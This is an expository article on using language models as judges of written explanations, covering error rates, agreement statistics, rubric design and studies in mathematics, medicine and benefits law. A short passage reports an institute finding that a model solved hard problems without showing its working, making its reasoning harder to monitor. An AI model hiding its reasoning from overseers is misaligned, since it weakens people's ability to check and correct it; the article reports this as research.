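# Using a language model to judge explanations: reliability, grading instructions and domain expertise

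## What an LLM judge is and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another system. Developers began using LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. At first the judges mainly graded chat replies, but they increasingly grade explanations, meaning the written reasoning offered for an answer, such as a proof, a worked physics solution, a doctor's grounds for a diagnosis or a legal argument. The model or person who wrote the explanation is the solver.

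In one school geometry problem, a point moves in rounds of three steps: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up two units, and a reflection in the y-axis. After six rounds it is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reprints the solution of a small model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. The model tried to undo all six rounds, but it counted each reflection or shift as a whole round, so it stopped after six steps, having undone only two rounds, and gave (−7, −1) as the starting point.

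That answer is correct only because two rounds of this procedure return any point to where it was, so the position after round four, which the model computed, is the same as the starting position. The solution doesn't mention this. A program that compares the final answer with the key passes the solution, but a grader of the reasoning should fail it, because the same method would give a wrong answer for most other procedures of this kind.

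Stronger models make such mistakes too, though less blatantly. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step, which a check of the answer alone would miss. Most of these errors did not affect the conclusion. They were slips in a line of attack that the model dropped or repaired, wrong side remarks, or numbers that could be off without changing the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24 solutions.

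### What goes into a judge and what comes out

An LLM judge is a model plus a prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models with five prompt designs and counted each pairing as a separate judge. This was sensible because the best prompt varied from model to model. A description such as "GPT-4o as judge" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the prompt.

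The prompt normally contains the question, the explanation, grading instructions and a format for the reply. It may also contain a reference solution (one known to be correct) or a rubric (a written list of criteria). A marking scheme is a rubric made for one problem, with points for particular steps and deductions for particular errors. Reference-free judging is grading with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

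The judge's output can be as short as "pass" or "fail" with a sentence of justification. Even this needs careful formatting, because a script usually has to read the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that all but the smallest models could put a verdict in double brackets, but only a few consistently returned a data object with no stray text around it.

Some prompts ask the judge to locate errors as well as detect them. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, includes one prompt that asks whether the whole solution is correct and another that asks for the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge returns true or false for every item in a rubric, along with the step of the solution where the item applies. Some items describe mistakes, so "true" can mean that the solution contains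 an error. The location matters because a judge can be right that a solution fails but wrong about where, and a pass/fail tally still counts that judgment as correct. The eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average when they had no reference answer, but named the exact first false step in only 26%.

The judge may give a score, say from 0 to 10, instead of a verdict. Scores allow for partly correct work, but someone has to decide how high a score must be for the work to count as sound. Mang and colleagues trained a judge on such a scale and found unsound reasoning in 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0 and still in 17.6% of those it scored 10.

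A judge can also compare two explanations and say which is better. This removes the need for a fixed scale, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of solvers. Pairwise verdicts also only rank explanations, so the winner may still be unsound. When two proofs are both flawed, one is usually less flawed than the other and can win on that basis.

Most judges are general models with a suitable prompt. Developers have also trained models specially for grading; *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J among them. These specialised judges can be less flexible. When Biskupski and Kleber gave Prometheus 2 their own prompts, it produced unexpected results, and they had to use its developers' prompt instead. Reward models are related to these judges but usually give only a number. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes how they score each response separately, and the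 response with the higher score is preferred.

Training a judge can also improve its results. Mang and colleagues compared their trained judge with a general model of similar size that had only a prompt describing the common errors. The trained judge was better at spotting right answers with bad reasoning (0.69 against 0.55 on the F1 measure, explained below). But it also had a marking scheme for each problem, and it had learned from the scores of a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training itself.

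### Where the method came from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the method its name and its first systematic test. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with the human choice in 85% of the comparisons where neither side called a tie. Two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties counted, agreement on the first part of each question was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between two humans.

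Those numbers concern which chat reply people prefer. The same paper also reported problems with judging mathematics and reasoning. On ten mathematics questions, each presented twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given its own separately written solution as a reference. Zheng and colleagues were puzzled that GPT-4 misjudged answers to basic problems it could solve when given the problem alone; the wrong answers it was shown had misled it.

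Twenty trials with a 2023 model establish very little about the judges of late 2026. The reference answers were also unreliable. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent.

### One hundred explanations

How good is a judge that agrees with the truth 73% of the time? An invented example shows why that figure settles so little. Suppose experts have sorted 100 explanations into 68 sound and 32 unsound, and suppose for now that the experts are right. The judge passes 96% of the sound ones and 75% of the unsound ones. In whole explanations:

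| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 65 | 3 | 68 |
| Unsound | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The judge can make two kinds of error, which are counted separately. The **harshness rate** is the share of sound explanations that it fails, here 3 of 68 (4%). The **leniency rate** is the share of unsound explanations that it passes, here 24 of 32 (75%).

Many papers report the same information as "sensitivity" and "specificity", but papers can use these terms in opposite ways. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, while for Yeadon and colleagues it is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. In the terms used here, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model and the best of the eight judges in the physics study, had a leniency rate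 of 27% and a harshness rate of 4% without a reference answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything, so its leniency rate was only 3% but its harshness rate was 92%.

**The pass rate.** Somebody who runs the invented judge without experts at hand sees only that it passed 89 explanations of 100. Lee and colleagues give the formula that connects this figure to the truth:

pass rate = (share sound × (1 − harshness)) + (share unsound × leniency)

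= (0.68 × 0.96) + (0.32 × 0.75) = 0.653 + 0.240 = 0.893

So the solver looks 21 percentage points better than it is. The judge's errors also make solvers look more alike. A second solver with 50 sound explanations in 100 would get a pass rate of 85.5%, so a real gap of 18 points between the two would appear as less than four.

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be run backwards:

share sound = (pass rate − leniency) / (1 − harshness − leniency)

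= (0.893 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.68

Because the correction divides by 0.21, each point of error in the pass rate becomes nearly five points of error in the corrected figure. In practice, the error rates also have to be estimated from explanations that both humans and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues work out a case with a better judge (30% leniency and 10% harshness) in which about 200 such examples are needed to narrow the true share to a ten-point range, however many more items the judge grades alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends publishing both error rates with any judge score. It adds that correcting two solvers' scores with one shared set of error rates becomes unreliable if the judge grades one solver more accurately than the other.

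**Agreement.** The judge and the experts give the same verdict on 65 + 8 = 73 explanations, so raw agreement is 73%. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would reach 68% agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Imagine that the judge handed out its 89 passes and 11 fails at random. It would then pass a sound explanation in 0.68 × 0.89 = 60.5% of cases and fail an unsound one in 0.32 × 0.11 = 3.5%, which makes 64% agreement by chance. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge actually covers:

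kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Real studies show the same drop from agreement to kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, had 85% raw agreement with the human raters and a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, because the raw figure also leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie. Without ties, and with both verdicts equally common, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.70. In medicine, the survey *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

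Kappa has an awkward habit of its own. Give the invented judge a new batch, 95 sound and 5 unsound, and keep both error rates as they were. Agreement rises to 92% while kappa slips to 0.21. For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose test sets are lopsided by design, leaves kappa out altogether and prints raw agreement with two alternative corrections. The leniency and harshness rates come through the change of batch untouched, which is the best argument for reporting them. (They would shift if the new errors were subtler than the old ones.)

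A high kappa also doesn't prove that a judge has read the reasoning. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, a program that only compared final answers would fail all 83 solutions with wrong answers and pass the other 154, including the 24 with a hidden error. It would agree with the study's labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.79.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of sound explanations the judge passes and the share of unsound ones it rejects. Here it is (96% + 25%) / 2, or about 60%. Random guessing would give 50%.

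**F1** combines the share of target items that a judge finds with the share of the items it picks out that are targets. It depends heavily on what counts as the target, so an F1 score is close to useless unless the target is named. If the target is unsound explanations, the invented judge finds 8 of 32, and 8 of the 11 it flags are unsound, so F1 is 0.37. If the target is sound explanations, F1 for the same table is 0.83.

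**Consistency**, or test–retest reliability, is a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that passes every item is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on this measure while markedly favouring answers because of their position in the prompt.

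Graded scores need other measures. **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. If the expert gives 7 and 4 and the judge gives 8 and 6, the distances are 1 and 2, and the mean is 1.5. **Correlation** measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge that always scores two points above the expert has a perfect correlation but a mean absolute error of 2. Such a judge is fine for ranking solvers but bad for deciding who has passed.

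**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one; 0.5 is guessing. It doesn't depend on a pass mark, so a judge that ranks explanations well can have a high AUROC even if its pass mark is in the wrong place. Yeadon and colleagues computed it from each judge's stated confidence that a solution contained an error. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.90 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.47. Changing the pass mark would not fix DeepSeek's judgments, because its confidence did not separate flawed solutions from error-free ones.

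## What can be graded in an explanation

The counts above require experts to have already sorted the explanations into sound and unsound. But two careful experts can sort the same explanations differently because they take "sound" to mean different qualities. The table separates eight qualities that people often confuse when they call an explanation good.

| Quality | Meaning | Can the text alone settle it? | What else the judge needs |
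|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | The answer is right | Rarely | The right answer, or the ability to find it |
| Valid steps | Each step follows from what comes before | Mostly | The field's rules of inference |
| True premises | The starting facts hold | No | The case file and knowledge of the field |
| Completeness | Nothing necessary is missing | In part | A standard for what the explanation must cover |
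| Clarity | The intended reader can follow it | In part | A description of that reader |
| Resemblance to expert reasoning | It relies on what experts would rely on | No | Criteria from experts |
| Usefulness | Acting on it gets readers what they want | No | The reader's goal and options, and a way to predict the result |
| Faithfulness | It describes how the solver really got the answer | No | Access to the solver |

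In mathematics, true premises and valid steps guarantee a correct conclusion, so a judge that could verify both wouldn't need an answer key. In medicine and law, the steps usually only make a conclusion likely, so a well-argued diagnosis can still be wrong. Except where mathematics guarantees the conclusion, an explanation can easily have some of these qualities without the others.

### Four test cases

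A pupil solving 9 − (x − 4) = 4 removes the bracket but forgets to change the sign of the 4, and writes 9 − x − 4 = 4, or 5 − x = 4. The solution of this new equation is x = 1, but the pupil makes another sign error, writes x = 5 + 4, and gets 9, which is the correct answer to the original equation. Substituting 9 back into the original equation, usually the best check, does not reveal either error. To catch them, a judge has to compare each line with the one before it, which requires only the text and some school algebra.

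Language models also reach right answers by bad reasoning, as in the geometry problem above. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check about 2,000 responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers.

Ye and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

share of right answers ≈ α + ε(1 − α)

Here α is the share of responses with valid reasoning, and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning lands on the right answer anyway. In other words, ε is the leniency rate of an answer check used as a judge of reasoning. The paper treats it as small, but its own figure suggests otherwise. If half of the model's responses were valid, ε would have to be about 0.36 to produce that 26%. (The 26% is itself the verdict of an LLM judge, so it comes with that judge's errors.)

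A valid argument can also start from a false premise. Suppose a clinical note says that a patient's kidneys work normally, that the standard dose of a drug is safe for people with normal kidneys, and that the patient can therefore have the standard dose. The conclusion follows from the premises, but if a blood test in the patient's file points to kidney failure, the advice is dangerous. The judge can't detect this from the note alone, so it needs the file. The file doesn't show whether the general claim about the dose is true. To check that, the judge must rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, or on a reference in the prompt.

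Whether an explanation is complete depends on the reader. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n because it is the product of three consecutive whole numbers. That proof is enough for a mathematician, but a student may not see that n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), that any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, or why divisibility by 2 and by 3 is enough for 6. If the grading instructions don't specify a reader, the judge has to guess one, and it may well supply the missing steps itself and credit them to the writer. Experts also overlook missing routine steps, so their grades don't necessarily show what a student could follow.

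Finally, a judge cannot always tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how its author reached the answer. Two students might hand in the same proof, word for word, though one worked it out and the other saw the answer first and then put together an argument that led to it. Both deserve the same grade for the proof itself. Only the first student's proof is faithful, but a judge can't tell which one that is because the texts are identical.

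Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the solver. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) mentions tests that insert a new reason into the input and check whether the explanation leaves it out. Some LLM judges are still prompted to score faithfulness without such experiments. In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge rates explanations of other machine-learning models from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. The judge gets the explanation, some context and (where the explanation concerns a single case) the prediction, but it can't experiment on the model, so it can rate only how faithful the explanation looks. Its ratings correlate fairly well with human ones (0.69), but people reading the same material would also be guessing about faithfulness.

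Recent models' written working may show only a small part of how they reach their answers. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A judge of such a model's explanation is grading an argument and can't assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

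### Working traces and finished explanations

Many models write pages of working, full of false starts, before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 traces to see what happens to the errors in them. Gemini models split each trace into small steps and labelled each step's role (a deduction, a plan, an assumption, a comment on earlier work). They also drew arrows between steps, for example from a premise to its result or from a claim to the step that contradicts it. Following the arrows back from the final answer shows which steps it depends on. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each deduction in the mathematics and science traces was correct.

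In the traces of three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), 79.6% of the errors did not contribute to the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

The model made many of the unused errors in approaches it then abandoned, and it corrected others immediately. In one chemistry trace, it gave the mass of an ethoxy group as 31, then stopped and recomputed it as 45. The models made about 19 such local checks per trace, compared with 6 checks of a whole solution. Where a local check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Some steps are also deliberately false. The traces contain 161 proofs by contradiction, in which the model assumes something in order to refute it. A judge that marked the assumption as an error would penalise a standard method.

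The figure of four fifths is rough. Whether an error counts as unused depends on the arrows, and the automatic arrows reached an F1 of only 0.65 on hand-labelled traces. A missed arrow could make an error look harmless when it wasn't. The solvers are also old by late-2026 standards. Still, the result fits the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, where most false steps didn't harm the conclusion either.

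A judge grading a reasoning trace should start from the final answer, work out which steps support it, and check those, rather than look for any error, since a long trace will nearly always contain one. It's normal for a model to try a false lemma in a trace and then drop it. But the writer of a finished explanation presents every line as true, so a false lemma that the writer never withdraws is a flaw in a finished proof even if the result doesn't need it. The prompt therefore has to specify whether the judge is reading a trace or a finished explanation.

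The solver's own remarks are only weak evidence of where the errors are. Steps that the three models commented on favourably were correct 78% of the time, but steps they commented on negatively were still correct 46% of the time. A judge that rejected a step whenever the solver wrote "wait, that's wrong" would therefore reject many correct steps.

### True reasons and useless advice

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the legal limit, and it owns a home that it could live in. Either fact bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, generates an explanation that attributes the rejection to the assets and cites the right regulation. The explanation is true, but it omits the home, which would still bar the family if it brought its assets under the limit and applied again.

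Arunkumar built a test around such cases. An explanation passes if changing the facts it names, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Arunkumar calls this recourse validity. For written rules a program can compute it exactly. Call a set of facts a reason if it is enough for a denial by itself and no smaller part of it would be. Then:

an explanation gives recourse ⇔ the changeable facts it names include at least one from every reason

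If an explanation names no fact from one of the reasons for a denial, the applicant can change every fact it does name and that reason will still force a denial. If it names at least one fact from every reason, some change to those facts will avoid a denial, because no set of facts that forces one is left intact. The housing case has two reasons with no facts in common, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation covers only one. If the reasons had shared a fact, naming that fact would have been enough.

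The study covers 141,750 explanations by 20 models across seven rule systems, including software permissions, food assistance and student aid. In six of the seven systems, almost no denial with several reasons had one that was enough to name on its own, so computed checks of correctness missed the problem. Whether an explanation named a rule that really applied predicted recourse well when there was only one reason (AUROC 0.93 for the smaller open models), but no better than chance on denials chosen because they had several (0.49 over all 20 models).

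Three LLM judges then each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions in a single prompt. The questions were whether the reasons given were true of the case under the policy, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and how good the explanation was overall for the person who had been turned down. The AUROC figures below measure how well each rating separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't.

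| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The correctness and outcome questions require different checks. A judge can answer the correctness question by looking up the cited rule and confirming that the family's assets are too high, without checking the rule about owning a home. To answer the outcome question, it has to apply the whole policy again to a family with fewer assets, where owning a home affects the result. GPT-6 Luna had the same rules, application and explanation for all three ratings, so missing information can't explain the difference between 0.62 and 0.97.

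The unhelpful question probably explains only part of the judges' high marks. Their correctness ratings also had almost no relation to the computed check of whether an explanation named a rule that applied (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), so some of the high marks may come from a tendency to approve explanations.

The good results for overall quality also need care, because they came partly from the order of the questions. The judges answered the vague question about quality immediately after the precise one about the outcome. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna the questions one at a time, on 700 of the same explanations, the outcome rating remained high at 0.97, but the quality rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

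Better wording didn't make every judge good. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 on the outcome question, and Arunkumar could tell it apart from the two good judges only because a program could compute the true outcome. A housing office has rules that can go into such a program, but a doctor has no comparable way to compute whether a treatment plan would work.

Recourse validity is also generous, because an explanation gets credit for naming the right facts even if its advice about them is poor. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell applicants what to change, then applied their suggestions literally. Between 25% and 34% of the explanations named the right facts, but only 17% to 21% led to an approval.

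Completeness doesn't determine usefulness either. Of the explanations that gave recourse, 23% left out some of the reasons. And a complete explanation doesn't help if the denial is based on something the applicant can't change, such as citizenship.

The strongest solvers seldom made this mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse in 99% of the denials chosen for having several reasons. But when four or more reasons applied, the average for the five frontier models was 84%, so these explanations still contain mistakes for a judge to find.

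### Reasoning like an expert

A doctor may distrust a correct prediction that rests on the wrong signs. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) assess whether an explanation relies on the evidence an expert would use. They call this expert alignment and treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. They measure it on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, including predicting sepsis from hospital records, classifying exploding stars and finding safe places to cut during gallbladder surgery. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model drafted criteria from the literature, and experts in the field corrected them. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk.

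GPT-5-mini grades an explanation by first breaking it into single claims. It sets aside claims that have no support in the input or don't help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group gets 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether it matches the criterion fully, partly or not at all. A claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, with 0 for those that GPT-5-mini set aside or could not place.

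Suppose an explanation makes five claims: the patient is 72, has a fever, has a fast pulse, seems anxious, and will probably develop sepsis. The age matches one criterion. The fever and fast pulse together satisfy another, which requires two symptoms from a standard list, so each of these three claims scores 1. The anxiety matches no criterion and the sepsis claim only repeats the prediction, so both score 0. The explanation's score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6.

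Because the score is an average over claims, irrelevant claims lower it but omissions don't. An explanation that gave only the patient's age would score 1. The score also doesn't depend on the answer. Havaldar and colleagues count "not at risk, because the patient is 37" as a full match too, and across the six solvers they tested, the link between expert alignment and accuracy was mostly weak or statistically insignificant. A judge with expert criteria can therefore establish that an explanation's claims are relevant, but not that they are weighted properly or that the conclusion is right.

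GPT-5-mini gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports one particular type of supernova. In their comments, the experts said they would have given it half marks, because many short-lived events in the sky fade like that. In a modest formal check of the grading, machine-learning doctoral students on the project reviewed 211 aligned claims and judged the scoring 92% accurate, with a kappa of 0.41 between annotators.

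### Clear to whom, and for what

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) borrow from the way teachers mark essays. Their evaluators must establish the task, the audience and the explanation's purpose before grading. That would resolve the case of the n³ − n proof, but it would also mean that the same text could legitimately receive different grades. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues account for this by prompting the judge to rate each explanation in turn as a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user.

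The rubric sorts explanations into three nested types. A commentary states a choice and a reason for it. A justification adds evidence, and an argument adds emotional appeals or qualifying phrases meant to persuade. A good commentary has to be grammatical, cohesive, well worded, concise, appropriate and coherent. A good justification also needs plausible evidence, and a good argument needs a clear stance as well. Evaluators answer yes or no on each point and stop at the first level where the explanation falls short.

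Two human experts and GPT-4o applied the rubric to 920 explanations of multiple-choice answers, written by people and by six models from 2024. They judged few of the explanations to be bad. The models' explanations failed almost always because they were too wordy, while the human ones failed mainly because they lacked coherence.

The eight requirements don't include a correct answer or valid steps. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers in the collection, and they acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly assess reasoning quality. Under such a rubric, a brief, well-written argument that gives plausible evidence for a wrong answer can count as a good justification.

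## Measuring a judge against human experts

Agreement with experts doesn't show that an LLM judge can replace them, even when the experts grade explanations correctly. The usual argument for LLM judges assumes that it does. Its two premises, that experts grade correctly and that the judge agrees with them, also need qualifying. Zheng and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 2023, noting that human ratings are slow and costly and that models already showed promise as replacements for human annotators in other tasks.

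### Experts disagree

When two experts disagree about an explanation, a judge can't agree with both. How often a judge agrees with an expert therefore means little unless we also know how often two experts agree with each other. Biskupski and Kleber found that their best judges agreed closely with human labels, but one person labelled all 534 items, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with those labels.

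*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how well judges agree with people to how well people agree with each other. Five judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and three people graded the same answers to questions about culture. On a rubric with checkable criteria, agreement was 0.418 between judges and people and 0.474 among the people, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. On two subjective rubrics they reached only 58% and 66%. The human level of 0.474 is itself modest, so even a judge that matched it would be meeting a rather uncertain standard.

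People sometimes call expert agreement a ceiling for the judge, which is nearly right. Suppose two experts each grade 90% of explanations correctly and make their mistakes independently. They give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If experts are each right 90% of the time but don't all make the same mistakes, a judge that never made a mistake would agree with each of them 90% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other. A judge that agrees with an expert more than 90% of the time must be repeating some of that expert's mistakes. So when GPT-4 agreed with people about chat replies slightly more often than they agreed with each other, it may have been more accurate than a typical rater, or it may have shared their errors. The direction of the errors also matters, because a medical judge could agree with clinicians as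 often as they agree with each other and still be worse than they are if most of its mistakes were incautious.

Human grades may not measure the intended quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes a score unreliable, because repeated measurements give different results. Systematic error makes it invalid, because the score measures something other than the intended quality. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, but this supports the judge's validity only if the human scores are valid.

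Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated each one's fluency from 1 to 5. One later paper asked its judge to rate a single summary from 1 to 3. Another used a scale from 1 to 100 and described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third asked its judge which of two summaries was more fluent, without defining fluency. All three papers compared their judges with the same human ratings, although the judges had been given different tasks from the annotators.

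This position paper is about tasks such as summarising and labelling text. The problem is probably smaller for proofs, because mathematicians share a fairly exact idea of what makes a step valid. A doctor's grounds for a diagnosis are more like summaries, because experts share a less exact standard for judging them.

### Right on average, wrong on single proofs

The second premise is that the judge agrees with the experts, but a judge can match their average grades while disagreeing on individual ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic grader built at Google DeepMind for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Experts and the grader both marked proofs by 14 models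 on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7.

The models' average grades from the two sources correlated at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

High correlations are easier to reach on this test because each average covers 30 proofs and the models' scores differed widely. On the advanced problems, the experts gave all but two of the models less than 25% of the marks, and gave the best one 66%. A fairly crude grader could separate that model from the rest.

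Luong and colleagues also compared the 840 grades individually in a confusion matrix, which counts how often each expert grade coincided with each automatic grade. The grader most often confused "incorrect" proofs with "partial" ones, which contain some relevant results. It sometimes missed a high-level logical error or marked down a correct proof for using an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues relied on human experts for their own main results and recommend using the grader in addition to human verification when individual grades must be accurate.

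They also tested judges on 1,000 individual proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. The judge had to choose one of four grades, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The most accurate judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the expert's grade on 54% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 44%. These figures are far less impressive than a correlation of 0.93, both because the judges had less help and because their grades weren't averaged. The test can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

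In an invented example that isolates the effect of averaging, three solvers each write 100 proofs, and a judge with a harshness rate of 20% and a leniency rate of 30% grades them all.

| Solver | Sound proofs | Sound proofs failed | Unsound proofs passed | Total passed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 16 | 6 | 70 | 22 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 24 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 18 | 50 | 26 |

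The judge ranks the solvers correctly, and its totals correlate perfectly with the true ones. B's total is exactly right because the judge failed 12 sound proofs and passed 12 unsound ones. But 72 of the 300 verdicts are wrong, and of the 50 proofs by C that the judge passed, 18 are unsound. The judge is therefore good enough for choosing between the solvers but not for determining whether a particular proof by C is sound. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the judge has the same error rates for all three solvers.

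Real judges show a similar gap when researchers compare them with each other. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The average correlation between judges was 0.99 for their rankings of the models but only 0.72 for their scores of individual texts.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

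Even agreement on single cases can come from features that have little to do with quality. One of Song and colleagues' tasks was to write an investment pitch for an education start-up in China after 2021. The pitch they reprint forecasts that revenue from after-school tutoring will grow 300% a year. China banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021, but none of the judges mentioned the ban. They gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident tone.

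Song and colleagues then made each judge write down relevant knowledge of the field, list its likely biases and draw up a rubric before grading. Claude's score for the pitch fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. In tests on two solvers, this procedure lowered the correlation between judges in all ten comparisons. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement was based on surface features such as fluency and layout.

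The pitch is good evidence that this can happen, but the wider result may have a simpler explanation. Judges that write their own rubrics are partly grading different things, so they would agree less even if their earlier grades had been careful. The correlation was about 0.24 with fully separate rubrics and rose to about 0.62 when the judges shared only the names of five headings, such as "content" and "style". The study also has no human grades, so we can't tell which set of scores was closer to the truth.

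Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had correct answers to compare with. They gave three judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) 400 pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

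effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × error correlation)

= 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Three judges that agree therefore provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. The formula measures the loss of information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. A developer without experts can't make up for their absence by showing that several judges agree.

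Agreement on a verdict is also weak evidence of agreement on the reasons for it. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges' choices between two responses with their judgments of the responses' individual attributes. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute judgments when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For explanations, it makes sense to compare the errors that the judge and the expert name, as well as their verdicts.

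### A different scale or a different quality

If a judge scores every proof two points too high, subtracting two points corrects its grades, but no change of scale will correct a judge that gives extra points for length. A correlation below 1 doesn't show which kind of problem a judge has. Researchers use item response theory to try to distinguish them.

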